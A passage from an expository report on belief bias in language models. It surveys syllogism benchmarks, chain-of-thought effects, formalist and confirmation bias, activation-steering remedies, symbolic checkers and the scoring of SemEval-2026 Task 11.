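| Gemma3-27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 87.3% | 97.5% |

(The paper also gives slightly different figures for Qwen3-14B with steps, a CE of 0.017 and an accuracy of 98.5 percent.)

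The content effect fell in nine of the ten models, and in several it came close to zero. The models improved most on the arguments they had judged least accurately, which were valid arguments with implausible conclusions. On these, Qwen2.5-32B went from 61 percent correct to 93 percent.

Writing out the reasoning made Qwen2.5-32B's errors much rarer but no less biased. With the four cells weighted equally, 94 percent of the remaining errors were on conflict items, almost the same share as with one-word answers. For Qwen3-14B, which had few remaining errors, that share fell from 90 percent to 64 or 78 percent, depending on which of its two sets of figures one uses.

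Qwen3-32B is the exception. Its CE was already low with one-word answers and did not fall with steps, although its accuracy rose. With steps, it got better at rejecting invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, but it still rejected about one in eight valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Judging from the percentages, the test had 87 of these valid arguments, and the model accepted 76 with steps and 78 without, so the difference could easily be chance.

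Models also don't always produce steps when asked to. Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered without them under two of the three wordings that Bertolazzi and colleagues tried. Its CE averaged 0.226 across the three wordings, well above the 0.147 in the table.

Problems with countable steps make it easier to see why steps should help. If Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, it takes several links to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. Comparing the sizes of a windmill and a toaster takes none, because anyone who knows roughly how big they are can answer at once. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, predicted that greater distance between two items should make them easier to compare in a familiar ordering but harder in a new one, where more distance means more links.

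Forty people and 15 of 18 large language models showed both effects. The researchers tested the models on familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and on new ones, such as invented people by height. With new orderings, the models needed to generate more text to reach their best accuracy on distant pairs.

The researchers then tested what happens when the two kinds of knowledge conflict. They trained small networks from scratch on ordering problems in which one ordering appeared very often, then gave them a problem that reversed it. When the networks had to answer immediately, they mostly followed the familiar ordering and scored worse than chance on the problem as stated. They reached the right answer when given enough reasoning steps, and they needed more steps when the two items being compared were further apart.

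If the number of steps needed to overcome prior knowledge grows with the length of the inference, an allowance of steps that removes the bias from two-premise syllogisms may be too small for longer arguments. A model with a low CE on syllogisms could therefore still show belief bias in a ten-step argument.

Lampinen and colleagues suggested that language models might have copied biased reasoning from human writing, or might have developed the bias on their own because most of their training text is true. The small networks of Russin and colleagues showed a content effect even though they were trained only on orderings, not human arguments. Copying is therefore not necessary to produce the effect, though it may still contribute in models that learn from human text.

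### How well do reasoning models do on syllogisms?

The largest test of conflict items is in Japanese. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 syllogisms whose conclusions follow from the premises but contradict common knowledge, like the flying penguins in the first section. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each conclusion followed. The researchers also tested them on just over 300 belief-inconsistent syllogisms from an older collection, NeuBAROCO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

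| Model | BIS Reasoning | NeuBAROCO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 99.7 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum effort | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, not thinking | 99.6 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2 | 61.1 |

The two rows for GPT-5-nano are the most informative because they differ only in reasoning effort. Raising the effort from minimum to medium cut the error rate on the new problems from 31 percent to about 1 percent. An evaluator who tested only the minimum setting would have concluded that the model often fails when logic and belief conflict.

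However, every argument in BIS Reasoning is valid, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100 percent. The test covers only one of the four cells needed to calculate CE, and it can't separate sensitivity from the response criterion.

This makes the low scores hard to interpret as well as the high ones. Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, said "yes" to only 7 percent of the arguments. Belief bias would produce that result, but so would a general tendency to answer "no". Nguyen and colleagues take scores far below 50 percent as a sign that a model prefers believable conclusions. But they also say that an early Japanese model, which scored 11 percent, deliberated until it ran out of tokens without reaching a decision. Its low score is therefore not clear evidence of belief bias.

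Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, made from 40 originals by swapping the order of the premises, replacing the terms with nonsense words, or both. They measured bias as accuracy on items where logic and believability agree minus accuracy on items where they conflict. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the difference was less than 2 points, and all four were at least 99 percent accurate. The test includes both valid and invalid arguments, so a model could not get these scores by always giving the same answer. This makes the results better evidence than BIS Reasoning that some models have very little belief bias on ordinary syllogisms.

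The results for the weaker models are less trustworthy. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which makes the items unbalanced.

| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A program that rejected every argument would get 64 of the 82 "agreeing" items right (78 percent) and 20 of the 78 "conflicting" ones (26 percent). It would seem to have a belief bias of 52 points, even though its answers don't depend on the content of the arguments.

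Something like this happened with Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model with an apparent bias of 28 points. It accepted only 43 percent of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. If it had been equally strict with believable and unbelievable conclusions, that strictness alone would have produced a difference of about 30 points, so its score is not evidence of belief bias. For Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, the same calculation explains about 23 of the 32 points, leaving about 9 unexplained. The correction barely changes the scores of the four best models, because they made few mistakes of any kind.

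Telling the models to think step by step made no clear difference in this study. But the prompt also told them to respond with exactly one word, so models without a separate reasoning phase had little opportunity to think step by step.

### Where does the bias persist?

Written reasoning can itself be biased. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to reason step by step about syllogisms and to ignore whether the statements were realistic. One of the arguments was this:

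- All cows are mammals. Some mammals are not birds. So no birds are cows.

The conclusion that no birds are cows is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. An argument of the same form has true premises, "all dogs are mammals" and "some mammals are not pets", but a false conclusion, "no pets are dogs". The model called the argument about cows "a classic example of a valid deductive argument" and explained that a bird can't be a cow "because a bird is not a mammal".

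That explanation would be valid if the second premise were that no birds are mammals. The model replaced the weak premise it was given with this stronger, true one. Each step sounds reasonable, and a reader who believes the stronger premise might not notice the substitution.

Maraia and colleagues say that this kind of failure recurred across conflict items, though they don't count how often. Their overall measure multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap between agreeing and conflicting items, so that a perfect, unbiased model scores 100. On English syllogisms, asking for steps raised the average from 58.1 to 72.0. Qwen2.5-7B gained a lot, going from 50.8 to 81.7, but Mistral-7B only went from 30.2 to 34.3. (Altering the models' internal activations worked much better, and the next section covers such methods.)

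The models were told to be concise and to finish within a few sentences, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. Qwen3-14B scored 83.1 in these experiments when it reasoned step by step, while its step-by-step results in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues would give about 95 on the same scale. Both studies drew their syllogisms from the same earlier collection. Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked the model to keep its thinking concise, so neither result shows how well it performs without a limit on its reasoning. The persistence of bias in these experiments is best taken as a finding about short explanations by fairly small models.

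*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) used a different test and found a large bias in at least one reasoning model. It looked at confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already thinks and resist evidence against it. The problems use invented words, so world knowledge can't help or hinder, and the only "belief" involved is the answer the model has just given.

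The problems involve rules that hold by default but have exceptions. Suppose that zorps normally hum and that Pell is a zorp. A model asked whether Pell hums should say "yes". If it is then told that Pell is one of the zorps that don't hum, it should change its answer to "no". The researchers took cases where the model had previously answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after supporting evidence with its accuracy after contrary evidence. They did this for default rules like the one about zorps and for properties that pass down a hierarchy of categories.

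The difference was statistically significant in 17 of 19 tests, covering nine models, one of which they ran both with and without thinking. GPT-5.1, which they classed as a standard model, had a gap of 94 points on default rules. It gave the correct revised answer only 3.5 percent of the time when the evidence went against it. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points without thinking and less than 1 point with it. (That last gap still counts among the 17, since significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect.)

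Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing from thinking on two sets of syllogisms, where it already did well without it, but gained a great deal on these problems. Thinking can therefore affect the model's biases even when its syllogism scores barely change. Not every reasoning model does as well. GPT-5-mini, which scored 99.7 percent on BIS Reasoning, had a gap of 67 points on default rules.

GPT-5-mini's answers were also inconsistent. After each new piece of evidence, Sadhu and colleagues asked whether the conclusion still held and whether the evidence had strengthened or weakened it. When the evidence went against the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly called it weakening 95 percent of the time, but changed its answer only 20 percent of the time. The researchers see this as a failure to act on what the model had recognised. The model may instead have treated a weakened conclusion as less likely but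 still the best guess, whereas the benchmark's rules count it as defeated. The researchers didn't test people on the problems, so it isn't known how often a careful human reader would make the same choice.

The comparison has a flaw like the one in BIS Reasoning. A program that always said "yes" would be right after all the supporting evidence and wrong after all the contrary evidence, so it would show the largest possible gap. The design has no condition in which a model has said "no" and should change to "yes". A general habit of saying "yes" can't fully explain the gaps, since GPT-5.1's dropped to 25 points on the category problems and GPT-5-mini's to almost nothing, but it could inflate some of them.

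The order of the questions also mattered. Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, seemed to have no confirmation bias on default rules, with a gap of −1 point. When the researchers asked about the effect of the evidence first and the conclusion second, the gap became 26 points. The gap for Qwen3-32B without thinking rose from 67 to 82 points. Testing with a single format can therefore miss a model's bias completely, even when nearly every other model shows the bias in the same test.

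### What about the strongest models of late 2026?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published belief-bias test of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 4. The nearest evidence concerns slightly older models and a different bias. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests whether models revise a belief consistently when the same pieces of evidence come in a different order or combination. The inconsistencies were small, changing the odds by about 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.26 decibans) and 14 percent for Claude Opus 5 (0.55 decibans). Thinking reduced the inconsistencies.

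Four models from 2025 were already close to perfect on short syllogisms, so it would be surprising if the newest models did badly on them. Short syllogisms would probably be a poor test of bias in the newest models, as simple sentence completions were for GPT-3.5, because a small bias is hard to detect when nearly every answer is right. Longer arguments, limits on reasoning and problems that require a model to revise its answers would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published results on these for the newest models either.

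### Can a model be too logical?

So far, this report has treated the answer that logic textbooks give as correct. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) looked at cases where ordinary speakers would probably reject that answer, and found that reasoning models usually give it anyway.

One of their examples is vacuous truth. In classical logic, "if A, then B" means only that A is false or B is true, so it is true whenever A is false. For example, from the fact that two plus two does not equal five, it follows that if two plus two equals five, there is a blue car outside. Most people would reject this inference because they expect the two halves of an "if" sentence to be related. Some logicians agree with them, and formal systems such as relevance logic require a connection between premises and conclusion.

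The other main example is a paradox that the philosopher Alf Ross described in 1941. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, "you are obliged to tell the truth" implies "you are obliged to tell the truth or lie". This is because something is obligatory if it happens in every situation where all the rules are obeyed, and whenever you tell the truth, you also "tell the truth or lie". But in ordinary speech, being obliged to do one thing or another suggests that either will do, and lying clearly won't.

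People also accept some inferences that are invalid in textbook logic. Told that you may have cake or fruit, most people would conclude that you may have cake. In standard deontic logic, the premise is true as long as at least one of the two is allowed, so it can be true when only fruit is allowed.

Ozeki and colleagues wrote 200 problems, 20 for each of ten patterns of inference, and gave them to four reasoning models and three others. When textbook logic and everyday usage agreed, the reasoning models gave the expected answer every time. The table shows how often models gave the everyday answer on four of the patterns where textbook logic and everyday usage disagree.

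| Inference | Textbook logic | Everyday usage | Reasoning models | Other models, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | Valid | Rejects it | 1% | 40% |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Valid | Rejects it | 13% | 50% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Invalid | Accepts it | 36% | 80% |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Invalid | Accepts it | 3% | 42% |

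The researchers call this preference formalist bias. They measure it as the rate of textbook answers minus the rate of everyday answers on problems where the two differ, so it runs from −1 to 1. The four reasoning models scored between 0.36 and 0.75. The other three scored between −0.41 and −0.12 when answering with steps.

Both groups had written out their reasoning, so doing that can't by itself explain the difference. Training seems to matter too. The reasoning version of Olmo 3.1, an open model, scored 0.36, while the ordinary version, built on the same base model, scored −0.12. Ozeki and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have become specialised in formal argument because so much of their training consists of mathematical and scientific problems.

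Formalist bias is separate from belief bias, not the reverse of it. Belief bias depends on whether a conclusion is plausible, while formalist bias depends on how a model interprets words like "if", "or" and "may". A model could in principle have both or neither. The model gpt-oss-20b had a belief bias of less than 1 point in the study by Poddar and colleagues and a formalist bias of 0.62 here.

The everyday answers also call for some caution. Gemini 3 Flash generated most of the candidate problems from a few examples, and people with expertise in logic chose among them. The researchers based their labels on patterns well known in philosophy and linguistics, but they didn't check at scale whether ordinary people agree with each label.

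A model can also reach the everyday answer for the wrong reason. In one problem, the premise was that you ought to recycle a plastic bottle, and the question was whether it follows that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. An ordinary Qwen3 model answered "no", which is correct by the everyday standard. It gave the good reason that the premise doesn't support incineration as an alternative. But it also argued that burning plastic at home is bad for health and the environment, which has no bearing on what follows from the premise and wouldn't have helped if the second option had been harmless. Some of what counts as everyday reasoning in this test may therefore be a content effect that happens to lead to the everyday answer.

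A test of belief bias has to use validity as its standard, because the bias consists in letting plausibility override validity, but it doesn't have to include disputed inferences. A test of how well a model understands everyday instructions needs a different standard, preferably one based on what people actually infer. If an assistant is told "you can pay by card or in cash" and doesn't conclude that it can pay by card, it has made a mistake, even if deontic logic doesn't support that inference.

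A test's instructions should state which standard it uses. When Ozeki and colleagues told the models to use strict formal logic and ignore conversational meaning, the ordinary version of Olmo went from −0.12 to 0.84, and an ordinary Qwen3 model went from −0.27 to 0.95. Both could apply the textbook rules but had been answering a different question. Telling models to answer as people naturally would was less effective. It brought the reasoning versions of Olmo and Qwen3 down to about −0.5, but OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still gave the textbook answer about half the time.

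## Why do models mix plausibility with logic, and can the mixing be removed?

Language models seem to mix plausibility with logic because their internal signals for the two overlap. Researchers have found this overlap in ten openly available models, and they can cancel much of its effect by altering the signals. On short syllogisms, leaving the verdict to a separate logic program works even better. But nobody has shown how the overlap arises, and some remedies lower the content effect without making the model better at logic.

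### How can a concept be a direction?

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. These numbers locate a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers locate a point on a map. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space.

A simple way to find a concept's direction is to average the activations for each of two classes and subtract one average from the other. Suppose each token's activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 2) for arguments a model calls valid and (1, 1) for arguments it calls invalid. The "valid" direction would then be (2, 1). To test whether the model uses this direction, researchers use a method called steering. They add (2, 1) to the activations for an argument the model would have called invalid and see whether the verdict changes.

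Bertolazzi and colleagues did this for two tasks. In one, models judged whether syllogisms were valid, and in the other, whether single statements, such as "all evergreens are pines", were true. The researchers took the activations at the last token before the answer and sorted them by the model's own answers, not the correct ones, because they wanted to know what the model treats as valid or true. Steering along these directions in the early layers changed almost no answers, while steering in some late layers changed nearly all of them.

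### Do validity and plausibility share a direction?

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues describe in most detail, the similarity between the "valid" and "plausible" directions was 0.48 to 0.64, though one caption gives the range as 0.53 to 0.64. The overlap is substantial, because unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions are usually close to right angles.

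In two control tasks, models judged which of two terms, such as "dogs" and "canines", is broader, and whether a request is harmful. The similarity between the "valid" direction and the control direction was only 0.10 to 0.13 for one task and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other. The first task used the same vocabulary as the syllogisms, and both required a choice between two answers, so neither the vocabulary nor the answer format explains the overlap between "valid" and "true". But "valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts on a claim, and part of the overlap could be a general signal for "this is right". A control task such as spotting grammatical mistakes would help to test that.

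A general signal of this kind would not obviously explain why the overlap is larger where the bias is larger. The researchers compared similarity with the content-effect score (CE) in 57 combinations of model, prompt wording and prompting style. The best-fitting line was:

CE = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity (plus 0.188 for one-word answers)

At a similarity of 0.6, the regression predicts a content effect of 0.26 for one-word answers and 0.07 for answers with written steps. The coefficient is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.10 to 1.01. The 57 combinations are also not independent, because they came from only ten models in three families.

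Finally, the researchers added or subtracted the "plausible" direction in some late layers, which reversed most of the models' verdicts on validity. The "valid" direction did the same to judgements of truth. This worked in nine of the ten models, but in the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reversed only about half of the answers.

The overlap alone makes this result likely. Suppose the two steering vectors are equally long, and the model changes its verdict halfway between the average valid argument and the average invalid one. Adding a vector with a cosine of 0.55 then moves the activations 55 percent of the way from one average to the other, which is just enough to change the verdict. The experiment adds evidence that the model uses the shared part of the two directions when it answers.

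### What does the overlap leave unexplained?

Chain of thought greatly reduces the content effect, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant difference in how similar the plausibility and validity directions are when models answer in steps rather than in one word (p = 0.625). Overlapping directions therefore can't fully explain the bias.

Written steps may make the verdict clearer before plausibility can affect it. In the researchers' plots, valid and invalid verdicts lie further apart after a chain of thought, with fewer cases near the boundary, so a shift of the same size from plausibility would change fewer answers. The plots cannot confirm this explanation because they show only the last token before the answer. The researchers suggest tracking the validity and plausibility signals through the whole chain.

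Why the directions overlap is also unclear. The researchers conjecture that valid arguments in training text usually have true premises, and so rarely have false conclusions. This is reasonable, because plausibility would then be evidence of validity, as it can be for people in ordinary life. A model that learns to predict the text would gain little from separating the two concepts.

But nobody seems to have tested the conjecture. One could train small models on texts with different proportions of valid arguments from false premises, then measure the overlap in each model. If the conjecture is right, models trained on more of these arguments should have a smaller overlap.

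### A reasoning circuit in a small model

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the components that carry out a syllogism, rather than looking for the directions that represent the verdict. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model from 2019. They had it complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are..." and counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B.

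To find the relevant components, they replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They then restored the original activations one component at a time to see which ones brought back the preference for C. The important components were attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another. They work roughly as follows:

1. Early heads match "all A are" with the first premise and favour the letter that followed it there, which is B.
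2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head in a middle layer uses this information to suppress B.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the text, and C overtakes B.

The model thus starts with the wrong answer and corrects it. When the arguments used letters as terms, Kim and colleagues found that switching off the heads in this circuit reduced performance, while switching off all the others did not. The same was largely true of arguments with true premises, such as one concluding that all men are mortal. When the premises were false, as in an argument that all pilots are blond, switching off the circuit still reduced performance, but the circuit alone no longer performed as well as the whole model.

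They also replaced the subject of the argument, such as "men", which should not affect the choice between B and C. This made no difference on average when the arguments used letters, but when they used words, the preference for the correct answer fell by 0.66 (on a log scale), though the effect varied a lot between arguments (±1.27). They concluded that other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, interfere with the circuit.

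This supports the view that models have some logical machinery that doesn't depend on content, and that knowledge interferes with it. But GPT-2 Medium was poor at syllogisms, scoring above 60 percent on only 4 of 15 valid forms and 4 percent on the worst. The task also included no invalid arguments, so it can't show why models accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The researchers found similar patterns in several other models, none with more than 1.5 billion parameters. Neither study tests whether the interfering heads cause the directions for "valid" and "plausible" to overlap.

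### Can steering remove the bias?

Bertolazzi and colleagues used their findings to design a remedy meant to push the model towards judging validity and away from judging truth. They averaged the model's activations over the whole validity task, subtracted the average over the plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations while the model judged syllogisms.

Steering lowered the content effect (CE) in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.072 but raised average accuracy only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, which implies that it shifted errors from some items to others instead of removing them. The table shows accuracy on items where plausibility and validity agree and on items where they conflict.

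| Qwen2.5-32B | Agree | Conflict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answers | 99.0% | 64.2% | 81.6% |
| One-word answers, steered | 85.8% | 78.6% | 82.2% |
| With written steps | 99.3% | 89.9% | 94.6% |

Steering removed both the help and the harm from plausibility. Writing out the steps reduced the harm without lowering performance on items where plausibility and logic agree. The researchers picked the steering layer and strength by looking at the results, so the steering figures may be somewhat optimistic.

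The paper reports a much better result for Qwen3-14B, with accuracy rising from 86.54 to 96.70 percent and CE falling from 0.213 to 0.043. But the paper's main table gives exactly the same accuracy for this model with chain of thought. That chain-of-thought figure is doubtful because the paper gives a different one elsewhere, and because it averages four cells, one of which is probably wrong. The cell is listed as 99.90 percent, but judging from the other percentages it had 102 items, and 101 correct answers would be 99.02 percent. The match between the two accuracies may be a coincidence, since 96.70 percent is compatible with a CE of 0.043. But it could also be a copying error, so the ten-point gain is weak evidence that steering improves accuracy.

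In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average activations behind a model's wrong answers from those behind its right answers, and used the difference to steer the model. Their measure of content effect, in percentage points, also counts the gap between valid and invalid arguments, as SemEval's does. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best steering strength cut the content effect from 44.0 to 6.4 points and raised accuracy from 58.2 to 73.6 percent. In two of the eight models, no strength helped when the prompt contained no examples.

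The vector seems mainly to change how readily a model answers "valid". Adding it generally made models more accurate on invalid arguments, while subtracting it made them more accurate on valid ones. Some models did best when the researchers subtracted it, which should have hurt accuracy if the vector pointed from wrong answers to right ones. In the terms used for the human experiments, the vector shifts the response criterion and need not improve sensitivity.

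Valentino and colleagues used this in their second method, which decides separately for each argument which way to steer the model. It finds the training arguments with the most similar activations and steers the model towards "valid" if most of them were valid, and towards "invalid" otherwise. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models that had not responded, accuracy rose from 77.8 to 92.6 percent and the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0 points.

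This shows that the activations contained more information about validity than the model's answers did. But the verdict now comes largely from comparison with 2,400 arguments that the researchers had labelled with the correct answers. The training and test arguments also used the same logical forms, so recognising a familiar form could be enough to reach the right verdict.

Maraia and colleagues trained small networks to convert the activations for an ordinary argument into those for a version with letters, such as "All X need Y". On their 100-point scale, this raised the average score in English from 58.1 to 97.0, a much larger gain than chain of thought gave. Fine-tuning, which trains the model itself further on examples, did about as well, reaching 95.9. The networks were trained only on English, yet they raised the average from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages. The gain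 was smaller in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, from 52.0 to 68.4. The training also used the correct verdicts, so the networks may have learned to recognise valid forms as well as to strip out content.

Steering can affect other abilities too. When Valentino and colleagues tested three steered models on longer deductions, two improved by 3 to 4 points, but Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 62.2 to 52.2 percent. Making a model ignore content is also a disadvantage when content should count. Gemma's score fell from 92.0 to 85.6 percent on a test where formal logic and factually sensible inference lead to different answers.

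### Does it help to extract the logical form first?

Another remedy is to have the model write down an argument's form before judging it. Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages in *Thinking in Schemas*. The model first works out the underlying form from the premises, then fits the argument to that form and decides whether the argument is valid. They report higher accuracy and a much smaller content effect than with existing methods. Examples in the prompt were enough for large models, but smaller ones needed training.

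Many teams tried related ideas in SemEval-2026 Task 11, the contest on syllogisms mentioned in the first section. The organisers wanted to find out how models could learn to reason independently of content. The contest had four parts, two in English and two in a dozen languages, and some included irrelevant premises. The results below are for judging validity in English.

*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of rewriting the arguments. With the original wording, accuracy was 92.1 percent and the content effect was 10.6 points. Rewriting the sentences in a standard form, such as "All B are A", raised accuracy to 99.0 percent and reduced the content effect to 2.1 points. Formal logical notation helped slightly less, with accuracy of 96.9 percent and a content effect of 3.2 points.

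Kartáč and colleagues had less success with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. When it judged its own translations into logic instead of the original sentences, its accuracy fell from 84.2 to 79.2 percent and its content effect rose from 14.7 to 20.2 points. The formulas still used ordinary words as names, so the translation had not removed the content. The model may also have been too small to reason well with formulas.

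Researchers have also trained models on arguments without real-world content. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real terms, and the model reached 96.3 percent accuracy with a content effect of 2.2 points. They list prompting and structured chain of thought among the methods that did not work for them.

### What if a checker gives the verdict?

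The most successful systems used the model only to translate. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in standard form, and a short program then checked whether that form was one of the 24 valid ones. The system got every answer right. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score by looking up the form in a table.

Kartáč and colleagues passed Qwen3-4B's translations to Prover9, a program that searches for logical proofs. On their validation problems, this raised accuracy from the model's own 84.2 percent to 95.8 percent and cut the content effect from 14.7 to 2.3 points. Of the 21 remaining wrong answers, 10 were due to incorrect labels in the data and 9 to differences between kinds of logic. One argument began "It is not true that any flower is a plant". The system treated this as saying that not all flowers are plants, while the contest organisers read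 it as saying that none are, so a perfect score also requires following the organisers' conventions.

A checker can't correct a bad translation. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) tested another logic program, Z3, on its own and found that it correctly classified about 98 percent of the invalid arguments but only 52 percent of the valid ones. A mistranslation usually breaks the link between premises and conclusion, so it tends to make valid arguments look invalid and rarely makes invalid ones look valid.

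Results were better when the answer came from a majority vote of five combinations of model and prompt, with Z3 used only when the vote was 3 to 2, as it was on 76 of 960 problems. Z3's answer differed from the majority's on 30 of those problems. It was right on 19 and wrong on 11, a net gain of 8 correct answers.

### Which remedy did best in the contest?

The contest ranked systems by a combined score:

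score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Here CE is the contest's total content effect in percentage points, not the CE that Bertolazzi and colleagues use. The official entry by Kartáč and colleagues had an accuracy of 95.29 and a CE of 3.21, so its score is 95.29 / (1 + ln 4.21), or about 39.1, which matches their published score. If CE were expressed as a fraction (0.0321), the score would be about 92.

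The logarithm makes the first few points of CE extremely costly. A system with 98 percent accuracy would score as follows:

| CE | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 98.0 | 57.9 | 44.7 | 35.1 | 28.8 | 24.2 |

A single mistake can have this effect. Suppose a test has 48 items in each of the four cells, about as many as the contest's English test. One wrong answer lowers the accuracy of its cell by 2.1 points, which gives a CE of 1.04 and a score of 58. A system with four wrong answers, one in each cell, would have a CE of 0 and a much higher score of 98.

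Kartáč and colleagues made this objection after simulating systems with no bias. At 98 percent accuracy, they expect chance alone to produce a content effect (CE) of 2.3 points, which would cut the score to about 45. Only four entries in the English validity task had a CE significantly larger than chance would produce. By their formula, reducing the expected CE to 0.1 at 98 percent accuracy would take about 25,000 items per cell.

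The table shows the results of the same formula for several systems. The last column gives the expected CE for an unbiased system of the same accuracy, with 48 items per cell.

| System | What gives the verdict | Accuracy | Score | CE | CE expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with fixed rules | Rules | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | Model | 98.4% | 45.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
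| Qwen2.5-7B trained on placeholders | Model | 96.3% | 44.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Five-way vote with Z3 | Models, or Z3 if close | 94.3% | 41.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B with Prover9 | Prover9 | 95.3% | 39.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 4 with Z3 | Z3 | 74.7% | 17.4 | 26.3 | 7.1 |

(The two systems with Z3 were tested on the contest's training problems, in batches of about the same size.)

The four systems in the middle show content effects about as large as chance would produce, or smaller. Their order therefore reflects accuracy and luck, and is little evidence of which remedy removes bias best. Gemini 3 Flash lost more than half of its possible score because of three or four wrong answers out of 191.

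Llama 4 with Z3 has a large CE on the contest's measure because of the gap in its accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, not because of plausibility. It judged 50.5 percent of valid arguments correctly when the conclusion was believable and 53.9 percent when it was unbelievable. For invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0 and 97.2 percent. The measure used by Bertolazzi and colleagues would give it a CE of about −0.02, or almost no belief bias.

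### Is the model itself any less biased?

Handing the logic to a checker makes the system less biased, but it leaves the model unchanged. Anyone who asks Qwen3-4B directly whether an argument is valid will still get its biased judgement. Steering also lasts only while someone applies it. Fine-tuning changes the model, but a low content effect on syllogisms doesn't show that the change extends to other kinds of argument.

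If people will only ever use the model together with the checker, the results for the whole system are the relevant ones. But they are not evidence that the model itself has learned to separate logic from plausibility.

Plausibility can also affect the translation. In one argument from Akinfaderin and Diallo, a premise read "There are no humans that are not made of glass", meaning that all humans are made of glass. The model translated it to mean that no humans are made of glass. Akinfaderin and Diallo attribute the error to the double negative, but the mistranslation is also true. Of the 11 cases in which Z3 wrongly overruled the majority, 8 had unbelievable content. This is weak evidence that content matters, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine if content made no difference.

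A system can mistranslate an argument and still judge its validity correctly. Muhamad and colleagues illustrate their method with the argument that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and any animal that does so is a feline, so all cats are animals. They translate this into standard form as the argument that all felines are animals and all cats are animals, so all cats are felines. That is a different argument, and all its statements are true. Because both versions are invalid, the checker would still give the correct verdict. The mistranslation may be a slip in the paper rather than something the system produced.

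## What happens when a familiar task is given unfamiliar rules?

Language models from 2023 did much worse on familiar tasks when researchers changed the rules, even when the new rules called for the same method. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98 percent of the time in base 10 but only 39 percent in base 9. In late 2026, researchers repeated one such test, which uses a shuffled alphabet, on five newer models. The best made almost no mistakes, while the weakest did worse than people on the harder half of the test.

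In the syllogism experiments, a model's knowledge of the world interferes with its logic. Here the interference comes from its practice with the usual version of a task. This is a relative of the content effects described so far, not another example of them, because the correct answer changes along with the rules. (Tests that keep the rules and only invent new names are different again, and the next section covers them.)

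### Changing the rules and nothing else

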